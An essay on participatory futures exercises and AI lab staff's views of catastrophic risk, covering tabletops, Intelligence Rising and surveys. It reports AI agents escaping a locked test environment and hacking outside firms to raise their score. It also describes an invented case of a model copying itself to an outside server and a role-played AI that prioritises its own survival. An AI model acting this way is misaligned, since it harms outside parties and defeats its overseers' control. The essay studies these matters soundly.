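# Participatory futures exercises and how AI lab staff perceive catastrophic risk

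## What are participatory futures exercises, and what might they change?

A participatory futures exercise is a structured session in which people build, act out or respond to possible futures. Armies, emergency planners and city governments have run these sessions for decades. Some AI companies and outside groups now run them on catastrophic risk from AI, which is the chance that an advanced system, or someone using one, causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a long power and water outage.

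In an invented example, six engineers at an AI company sit around a table. The facilitator, who runs the exercise and often decides what follows from the players' actions, hands them a card. According to the card, one of the company's unreleased models may have copied part of itself to an outside server last night. The logs are ambiguous, and a product launch is two days away. The engineers have twenty minutes to decide whether to stop the launch, wake the chief executive, call the government, or wait for better logs. The facilitator then hands them a second card describing a worse situation.

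Real exercises come close to this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one that centered on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident (an AI system acting outside its developers' control) at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models. Signs of foreign interference emerged later in the scenario.

An afternoon like that might leave the engineers thinking that such an accident is more likely than they had thought. They might object more readily the next time a launch looks rushed, or ask to move to a safety team. Or they might carry on as before. Researchers have published very little on which of these happens inside AI labs. Most of the usable evidence is about other people, such as students, medical staff and government officials, and how far it applies to lab engineers has to be judged separately for each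 finding.

### What people do in each form

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an unfolding scenario and decide at each step how they would respond, without moving any real equipment or money. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's exercise manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), distinguishes the tabletop from the drill, in which people carry out a procedure and evaluators measure the result against a standard. One of the aims it lists for a tabletop is to "achieve changes in perceptions about plans, policies, or procedures". Such changes need not affect how people perceive the risk itself, since a player can lose faith in an evacuation plan without thinking a flood is any more likely.

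In a role-play, each participant acts for an assigned person, company or government. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a dozen people around a conference table, one playing the US president and another representing the whole AI safety community. Its author, Steven Adler, played the AI. He used to lead dangerous capabilities testing for OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler* page. A dice roll determined that the AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

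*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites a 1961 experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to act out. An engineer who plays a defence minister for an afternoon may therefore notice things they would otherwise miss, or may just pick up the minister's blind spots.

The two forms overlap a good deal. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes tabletops in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the officials had two turns to respond.

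In a scenario workshop, participants criticise several ready-made futures and then design their own. Andersen and Jæger (2001), in *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark*, explain how the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, runs these workshops. Citizens, policy-makers, business representatives and experts meet, typically for two days. They start by saying what they like and dislike in each scenario, drawing on their own experience, and don't have to pick the most likely one. They then develop a vision of their own and finish with an action plan that assigns responsibility for each proposal. Andersen and Jæger add that the topic has to lie within the participants' sphere of action, with some decisions still open. If a company used the method after fixing a launch date, its engineers might have little left to design.

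The premortem is the shortest of the four forms and the easiest to fit into a working week. In the version described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a team hears the plan for a project, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been shared, and the project manager later uses the lists to strengthen the plan. Participants explain a single given failure, without playing roles or following an unfolding story.

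The facilitator strongly affects how an exercise goes. FEMA wants an experienced facilitator for a tabletop exercise, while the Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), written for sessions of about an hour on AI incidents, lets anyone in the organisation do it. That seems fine if the facilitator only reads out cards and keeps time. It is harder to accept if the facilitator also decides the outcomes of players' actions, because the facilitator's own beliefs about the world then shape the story everyone remembers.

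The debrief partly remedies this. It is a guided discussion after the exercise in which participants say what happened and what they take from it. In the role-plays that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator used the debrief to reveal whatever had stayed hidden, and players recorded where they disagreed with the rulings.

These forms come from separate traditions. Avin and colleagues trace role-play to wargames, which Prussians developed in the late 18th century to teach strategy safely. By the 1960s analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes, and Herman Kahn at RAND, an American research institute, was pioneering scenario analysis, in which planners prepare for several plausible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, credit Shell's handling of the 1973 oil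 crisis with popularising the method in business. The word "participatory" has a different source. Ramos, Sweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Our futures*, use "participatory futures" to mean a mix of futures studies and public engagement that aims to loosen experts' hold on long-term thinking. They list technology companies among the places where those experts work, so applying the term to AI lab staff stretches it somewhat.

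### What the exercises are for

Some organisers use these exercises to train participants to respond to an incident. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that a US government cyber defence group brought more than 50 AI experts together in June 2024 for a four-hour tabletop exercise. Officials from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the session, which dealt with how government and companies share threat information. OpenAI likewise describes its own exercises as preparation in a statement to Curi for *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). Such an exercise has worked if participants know whom to call and do so sooner, even if they are no more worried than before.

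Other organisers want to find out what could go wrong. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and subject experts worked through the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. One reason to use a group is that people are bad at thinking through a conflict alone. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices forecast conflicts very poorly when told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions. Exercises of this kind are meant to produce a list of failures that nobody had thought of, and any change in the players' beliefs is a by-product.

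Other exercises are intended to change minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one of the two purposes of *Intelligence Rising*, their role-play about a race to build advanced AI, is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks (existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future). Calling this "raising awareness" assumes that the risk is real and that players underrate it. Someone who thinks the organisers overrate it would call the same effect persuasion. It matters a lot whether the scenario is a fair picture of what could happen, but drama makes a game more engaging. Avin and colleagues say that they sped up the game's timeline partly for this reason, and that they tell players about this bias in every debrief.

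Most exercises mix these purposes, which can work against each other. In *The premortem*, Collins summarises an experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 university students judged a plan for a swine flu lockdown using one of five methods. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rebounded most in the premortem group. Students judging a flu plan are very different from AI engineers judging their own product, but training exercises also tend to end with solutions, so a crisis team could finish one both better prepared and calmer about the risk. Perhaps the team would be right to feel calmer if the solutions were good, but an organiser who wanted to alarm them would consider the exercise a failure.

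### From taking part to action

People who hope that exercises will make AI development safer usually have something like this sequence in mind:

taking part → risk perception → safety attitude → intention → action

Risk perception is how likely, severe and near a person judges a harm to be. A safety attitude is how much weight the person thinks safety should get against speed, cost or other goals. An intention is what the person plans or says they will do. The actions that matter most for lab staff are speaking up, whistleblowing and choosing what to work on. Speaking up means raising a concern with colleagues or managers inside the organisation. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, through formal internal channels or outside the organisation. Choosing what to work on can mean moving to a safety team or turning down a project.

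A change at one link need not reach the next. An engineer may come to think a catastrophe is twice as likely and conclude that the company should go faster, so that a less careful rival does not get there first. The engineer's risk perception has risen, but their safety attitude has moved in the "wrong" direction. Another engineer may want safety to count for more but form no plan, because safety looks like some other team's job. A third may plan to raise concerns but fail to do so in a meeting with their manager. Psychologists call the difference between what people say they would do and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. FEMA's advice on tabletop exercises gives a reason to expect such a gap here. It says facilitators should remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". This is a sensible way to get people talking, but it means that a junior engineer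 who objects during the exercise has practised objecting without facing consequences.

The losses at each link add up. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who reach one link go on to the next. Of 100 engineers who take part, 50 would change their perception of the risk, 25 their attitude, about 12 their intentions and 6 their behaviour. An organiser who surveyed the engineers as they left would find the 50 whose perception had changed.

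An exercise may also change action without changing belief. In one of Klein's cases, a team was working to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A team member who had kept quiet through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would run for hours on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Nobody in the room seems to have needed convincing that the risk was real, but the premortem made naming problems the task. If AI lab staff are already worried and mostly silent, an exercise that leaves their beliefs unchanged could still be worth running, and a study that measured only beliefs would miss the benefit.

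### How to read the evidence

Many of the available numbers come from pre/post studies, which ask the same people the same questions before and after an event, often without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an example, although the event was a talk and discussion at Harvard University, with no role-play. Among 89 attendees who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development leads to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

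The event may have changed their minds by twenty points. But the talk centred on a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience could guess which answer the speakers would welcome. The shift could therefore reflect a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they sense what the organisers hope to hear. Lab staff may feel this effect more strongly, at least when their employer runs both the exercise and the survey.

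The attendees also chose to spend an evening hearing about extinction. Their median of 50% before anyone had spoken suggests they were an unusual group, and what influences them may not influence an engineer whose manager scheduled the session. A lab could avoid much of this self-selection by sending whole teams instead of asking for volunteers.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether an exercise caused a later change. Ramos and colleagues describe an exercise for the state of Hawaii in which participants walked through rooms made up as four versions of the year 2060, and they credit it with a 2012 state climate law. They may be right, but the state planning office had commissioned the exercise as part of its existing work on climate change, so the law might have passed anyway.

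Collins describes the cleanest comparison, in which Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams. They trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave every team the same plan for a new torpedo fuse. The premortem teams found more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible. Because the teams were formed at random, the method is the most likely explanation for the difference. These participants resemble AI lab staff more than those in most studies do, but the study measured what teams wrote down in 45 minutes, which tells us little about what participants believed or did a month later.

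That requires a follow-up measurement weeks or months later, which few studies have. Andersen and Jæger report that participants in the Danish workshops called them an important learning exercise soon afterwards, but that nobody monitored long-term change in the four communities. *AgentBnB* (2025) tested a browser-based cybersecurity tabletop exercise on four graduate-level volunteers, who filled in a questionnaire straight after playing. They had not answered questions beforehand and there was no other group, so their replies cannot be compared with anything. Ramos and colleagues, who advocate participatory futures, concede that evidence for the approach is limited and that organisers often skip robust evaluation.

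Finally, effect size is how big a difference is, rather than how sure we can be that it exists. A common measure divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Suppose engineers who took part put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% on average, similar engineers who did not take part put it at 20%, and the standard deviation is 25 points. The effect size is 5/25, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of those who took part would be above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the exercise did nothing. A large enough study could detect this effect with great confidence, even though it would be hard to notice in everyday conversation with the engineers.

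To interpret an effect size, readers need to know what the researchers measured. Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 finding that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30%. Collins went back to the original study and found that participants had produced about 30% more reasons, but nobody had checked whether the reasons were any good.

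## What do AI lab staff already believe about catastrophic risk?

How much an exercise can change people's views depends on what they already believe. An engineer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% could become much more worried, while one who already puts it at 30% probably doesn't need a role-play to learn that AI is dangerous and might benefit more from practising how to object to a launch. Many staff at the leading labs went public with their fears in 2026, but it is hard to say what share of staff are worried, because nobody seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of lab employees.

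### What staff said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. A copy of the list of signatories that a GitHub user saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 names, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from other firms.

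Those are small shares of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from that evening that divides the signatures by LinkedIn headcounts. The result is 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, though the Google DeepMind signatures seem to include people from elsewhere in Google. The organisers also appear to have concentrated on prominent employees. So at least about a tenth of Anthropic's staff supported the request. The rest may have disagreed, wanted something stronger, or not read the email.

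A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is. The statement mentions a "real risk" that AI capabilities outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, but it doesn't mention extinction or call for slowing down now. thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and allowed people with different views to sign. Signatories did express different views in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

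Signing the later statement was also fairly safe, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, had no such backing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current Anthropic employees among the statement's signatories, four from OpenAI, five from Google DeepMind, and nobody from the leadership of any of the three. Fear may well have grown between the two petitions, but the later one also made a much milder request and had support from company leaders.

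Four months later, anonymous staff went much further. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

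These worries are closer to daily work than guesses about extinction are, so the report is especially relevant to exercises about launch decisions. But nobody put a number on "many". The two companies have about 16,000 employees combined, according to the LinkedIn figures, and people who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than people who don't.

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there ...".

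Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), said AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

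Hubinger and Marks are unlikely to be typical of lab staff, because their job is to study what could go wrong with AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a cluster of warnings and departures as early as February, but resignations are an even less representative sample, because staff who are comfortable with the risk have no reason to resign publicly over it.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure like 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If an engineer answered 10% before an exercise and 15% after it, their belief might have changed, or they might have picked a different number to express the same uncertainty.

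### What the surveys add

The large surveys cover AI researchers in general. The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered one question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. These answers predate everything that alarmed lab staff in 2026. The same group ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists its results only as "coming soon".

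A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety, which earlier surveys had not done. The least familiar were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about the risk may make people worry, which would be encouraging for anyone who runs exercises to raise concern, or people who already fear AI may have more reason to read about it. People who know the subject well also tend to change their views less when they hear more.

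Open-ended questions get very different answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what 3,718 researchers wrote when asked "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named an existential threat, with similar shares in universities and industry. More worried about controlling future systems, and many more worried about how people use AI once it leaves the lab. These answers are compatible with the 2023 numbers. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud or surveillance, perhaps because those are already happening.

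However, "industry" is a broad category, and most of it is nothing like a frontier lab. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, separates frontier-company researchers from academics, and the two groups differed sharply. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company had engaged with scenarios in which AI automates AI research, and they said colleagues discussed them regularly. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries unprompted. Academics had often given these scenarios little thought. The interviewees disagreed about which group had the more accurate view. Some said academics could lose funding for discussing such scenarios, while sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and have a motive to exaggerate.

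An exercise about runaway AI research would probably be new to many academics, but staff at a frontier lab may have already discussed the scenario informally with colleagues. Discussing it doesn't mean they think it likely, and interviews can't show how common a view is.

### Why staff differ

Part of the difference between labs comes from hiring. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and ranks AI among the most neglected risks. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew.

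Anthropic tries to preserve that culture through a special interview. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) describes an interviewer asking an applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another candidate admitted online that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The interview may select people who share the founders' worries, but it may also select people who can tell what the interviewer wants to hear, and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching. According to one of Axios' sources, Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. But recruiters and salespeople from Anthropic signed the July statement, so concern there isn't confined to the early researchers.

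Staff also know things that outsiders don't. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies, and that some internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote beside his signature that the recent pace had been "a shock".

Some of what alarmed them was public. On 21 July, a week before the statement appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Staff who dealt with that incident have already been through something like a loss-of-control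 exercise on real servers, so a scenario card in a tabletop exercise might add little.

Senior staff presumably have access to more information, which could explain why Marks finds them more concerned. But many senior people at Anthropic are also early employees, who were already worried when they joined.

The effect of pay on these beliefs is harder to assess, because no study here measures it. Employees who hold a lot of stock have a strong motive to believe that their company is doing the right thing. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of public trading in November, though its value has since fallen towards $1 trillion. But if owning stock simply made people less worried, senior staff would be the least worried, because they probably own the most, and that fits badly with Marks's observation.

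Perhaps money has more influence on what people say in public, or on what they think ought to follow from the risk. In a 2022 memo, Amodei put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) notes that in a television interview this September he called the "chance that things go wrong" "not all that high". So8res is a critic of Anthropic, the two statements are four years apart, and Amodei may have changed his mind. But an organiser who surveys staff should at least ask them who they think will read their answers.

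The memo comes from the Washington Post's November account of Anthropic's culture, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) excerpts at length. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company. They said Amodei leads staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, and that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans. One former employee summed up the attitude as putting on "our capes" and gaining power because "we're doing it responsibly". Amodei described the aim more warmly in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February, saying the company had done well at "making everyone feel the mission".

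According to the Post, Anthropic employees absorb both the belief that AI is extremely dangerous and the belief that Anthropic is the right company to build it. A participatory futures exercise could strengthen either belief. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Coxon urged lab researchers to examine the consequences of their environment, apparently with the influence of company culture in mind.

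### When people are already worried

Marks says companies keep building something they believe could cause human extinction because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Suppose an engineer believes that the chance of extinction is 10%, and also that a more careless lab would take the lead if theirs paused alone. Continuing to work there is consistent with both beliefs. An exercise that raised their estimate to 20% but left the second belief unchanged might not affect their behaviour. To do that, it would have to change their view of what one lab, or one person, can achieve.

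Many worried people also seem to work on something other than safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This rough figure comes from an opinion column and depends on whom you count. But the July statement had more signatories than any airliner has seats, so if Olson is roughly right, most of them work on other things. Some may have good reasons, such as having skills that safety teams don't need. People also disagree about whether those who are worried should stay at the labs.

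Another obstacle is that people may not know how worried their colleagues are. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that slowing down becomes possible once everyone sees that everyone else wants it too. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous, even though many executives signed. Some may dislike publicity, but others may not have wanted their managers to know. An exercise in which six engineers discover that they all would have stopped a launch could show them that their colleagues are worried too.

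That would help less with a team like the OpenAI staff Coxon described, if he described them fairly, because they would first have to take the danger seriously. An organiser can't tell which kind of team they have without asking people what they believe before the exercise.

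## What happens in an exercise about advanced AI?

In *Intelligence Rising*, the best-documented exercise about advanced AI, players role-play a race to build it. They often argue for caution and then deploy the most powerful system they can build anyway. The exercise grew out of a free-form game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017, and a five-day workshop in 2019 gave it proper rules. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that there are now five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

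### The rules of *Intelligence Rising*

Players split into four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, ask players to act as their character might. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it don't work. A lab would therefore have to set aside most of a working day.

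Each turn represents about two years. A team can take two policy actions per turn, and these can be almost anything the players think of, such as signing a treaty, poaching researchers or blockading Taiwan. Because of this limit, a government team that uses its turn to deal with disinformation and an election has no action left for a danger that is still a few years away.

Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. The tree has four levels, and the top level consists of AI systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did ("top-level systems"). Some projects make AI more capable and others make it safer, and both draw on the same capacity.

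All four teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, dealing with secret moves in private. Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget, which the facilitator uses to judge whether an action succeeds. New technologies create "concerns", such as job losses or new weapons, that harm the world unless somebody uses an action to deal with them. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and, in an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

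Dice settle many uncertain outcomes. At the end, each team that deploys a top-level system rolls to find out whether it is safe. If any of these systems is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

### An invented turn

This example turn, its numbers and its dice rule are invented. Alphabet has 6 research points, but its next advance in language AI needs 5 and a safety project needs 3. It can't finish both, so it secretly puts 5 points into the advance and 1 into safety. It uses its policy actions to announce a safety institute with the US government, which adds a point to its soft power, and to hire researchers, which will give it an extra research point next turn.

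The US team bans chip exports to China and passes a law against AI disinformation. China builds chip factories and secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research. Tencent, which is behind, spends its points on safety.

The facilitator turns to the theft. China's cyber power is 6 and Alphabet's is 4. Each side rolls a six-sided die and adds its score, and the attacker needs the higher total. China wins with 26 of the 36 possible pairs of rolls, a 72% chance. China rolls a 3, for a total of 9. Alphabet rolls a 4, for a total of 8, so the theft succeeds.

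China passes the research to Tencent, so two companies now have the new technology. It is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and nobody has used an action to address this risk, so the facilitator lowers global stability from 5 to 4. Next turn, Alphabet's players will notice that Tencent has caught up, but they won't know how. They will probably put even less into safety.

Suppose the US team had helped to defend Alphabet's servers instead of passing the disinformation law. A facilitator who thinks such help works well might add 2 to Alphabet's score, cutting China's chance to 42%. A more sceptical facilitator might add 1, which would make it 58%. What the players learned about cybersecurity would therefore depend partly on the facilitator's guess.

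### What players did in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, and most of the others were for universities, student groups, think tanks and training courses. Only four were for AI companies, in May and September 2021, April 2022 and May 2023. Outside the conferences a game usually had 8 to 12 players, so perhaps 40 people played in those four. Three of the four took place before ChatGPT came out. The paper does not report separate results for the AI company games.

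No team in any of the games delayed deploying a top-level system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about AI safety, and the company teams had often spent a good deal of time convincing governments that it mattered.

There are several possible explanations for this seemingly damning choice. Players were supposed to act as their company would, so someone who deployed as Alphabet may have been predicting what Alphabet's leaders would do. The choice also came at the end of a long game, when players presumably wanted to see what would happen, and it put no one in real danger.

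The scoring can also give a team a reason to deploy when holding back would be safer. Suppose two companies are ready to deploy, and each has an 80% chance of having built a safe system. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If one holds back, the chance of a safe outcome for the world rises to 80%, but that company may give up its chance of winning. A team that expects its rival to deploy regardless is in the same position as the engineer who keeps working at a lab because a more careless lab would otherwise take the lead.

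So the finding is little evidence of how much weight the players themselves would give to safety. But it suggests that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people stop once they are near the end of a race.

Some teams paused before reaching the top level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this frequently led to better outcomes, although they think such caution is perhaps less realistic. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, sometimes only from mid-game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this could reflect a player's own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. If pausing is easier before a system exists than after, it might be better to centre an exercise for lab staff on a decision months before launch.

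All of this comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. To write the paper, each listed answers to three broad questions, and a colleague who had not facilitated any games then led a session in which they grouped the answers into themes. The facilitators had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. I would trust the claim that no team refused to deploy more than the paper's many claims about what happened "often", because a refusal would have been memorable.

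### What players seem to have learned

The facilitators report that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which they had not expected when they started. In their view, playing made it normal to talk about AI transforming society, a topic that can seem too speculative for professional settings. Players who arrived confident in their forecasts came to appreciate how uncertain the future is. Many also learned that a well-meant plan can fail because of other people's goals.

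Some of this would be new to academics and officials but familiar to engineers at frontier labs, whose colleagues already discuss such scenarios. The facilitators noticed that as players' prior knowledge of AI risk grew over the years, games focused more on races and coordination. Lab staff might therefore learn more about why worried people fail to stop than about whether AI is dangerous. They might also learn about security, because theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games and often surprised the victims late in the game, when they had little time to recover.

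Players reportedly tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophe later. This change is particularly hard to interpret because the technology tree produces more dangerous systems as the game goes on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take it as a sign that the game expands players' perspectives. But a player who ignored disinformation in the last turn because a rival was about to deploy a top-level system was responding sensibly to the game, and might worry about disinformation again afterwards.

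Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling their observations "facilitator impressions" formed during and immediately after games. They promise a separate study of players based on surveys and interviews, but its results do not seem to have been published yet. Without them, nobody can say how many players changed their minds, by how much, or for how long.

We know most about the beliefs of the facilitators. All three became significantly more worried about an AI race, especially about the chance that a country falling behind would attack the leader. They also became more accepting of the idea that China might "win", as long as an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. But they had spent years designing and running the game, and AI advanced enormously over the same period, so their experience is a poor guide to how one session would affect an engineer.

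They also came to believe that giving people information or lobbying them isn't enough to change how companies develop AI, and that the incentives have to change. If they're right, even a vivid afternoon exercise may not make lab staff act differently. This is less of a problem if the players are executives, who can change some of those incentives themselves.

### Playing the AI

Someone plays the AI in the *AI 2027* exercise, but nobody does in *Intelligence Rising*. Adler played the AI in the *AI 2027* session he described in June 2025.

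The exercise starts from *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems help build better AI systems until they far surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027. They wrote one ending in which the race continues and another in which people slow down. A facilitator from their team guides about a dozen players through 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months. Players pursue their characters' goals while AI abilities accelerate at the pace of the forecast. The AI player becomes more capable every round, including at training its own successors.

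Adler first rolled dice, which determined that his AI would prioritize its own survival. He then had to achieve that goal against people with experience in fields such as AI and national security.

In *Intelligence Rising*, players learn immediately from a final safety roll whether their system is safe. If a person plays the AI instead, that person can lie, bargain and wait. Players who have to work out whether to trust the AI may get a much clearer idea of how people could lose control of one.

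However, a human is a strange stand-in for a superintelligence. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's, so the exercise may make a superhuman AI look easier to beat than it would be. The dice could instead make AI seem more dangerous than it is. If organisers set them so that half of all AI characters are misaligned (pursuing goals their makers didn't intend), about half of all groups will face a misaligned AI, whatever the real chance is.

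Adler describes playing a misaligned AI in "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk". The subtitle in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, is "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". He did not need the exercise to convince him that AI could be misaligned, because he says he already believed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He singles out the perspective the role gave him on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. Someone could gain that perspective, and picture a catastrophe in much more detail, without thinking it any more likely.

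Adler used to work at OpenAI, so his case is more relevant to AI lab staff than most. But he is one person, he had already left the company, and people whose views didn't change have little reason to write about the exercise.

### Exercises built for governments

RAND's exercises are about what governments should do in a crisis. The virus exercises that Shenk and colleagues reported belong to the *Infinite Potential* series, which also covers a robot uprising (*Insights from the Robot Insurgency*) and economic collapse. The economic report, *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), draws on 26 games about a period in which the economy, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all fail.

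Those games mainly produce a list of problems, recommendations and capabilities that participants think a government would need. The list could be valuable even if no player's beliefs about AI risk changed. The drawback for a lab is that an engineer would be practising someone else's job. Advising a president during a crisis is very different from telling a manager that a test result looks wrong, so practising one may not help much with the other.

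### Who steers the story?

The three facilitators in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' paper helped design the game, ran it, and wrote up what they learned from it. They acknowledge that they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, so the facilitators are likely to disagree less with one another.

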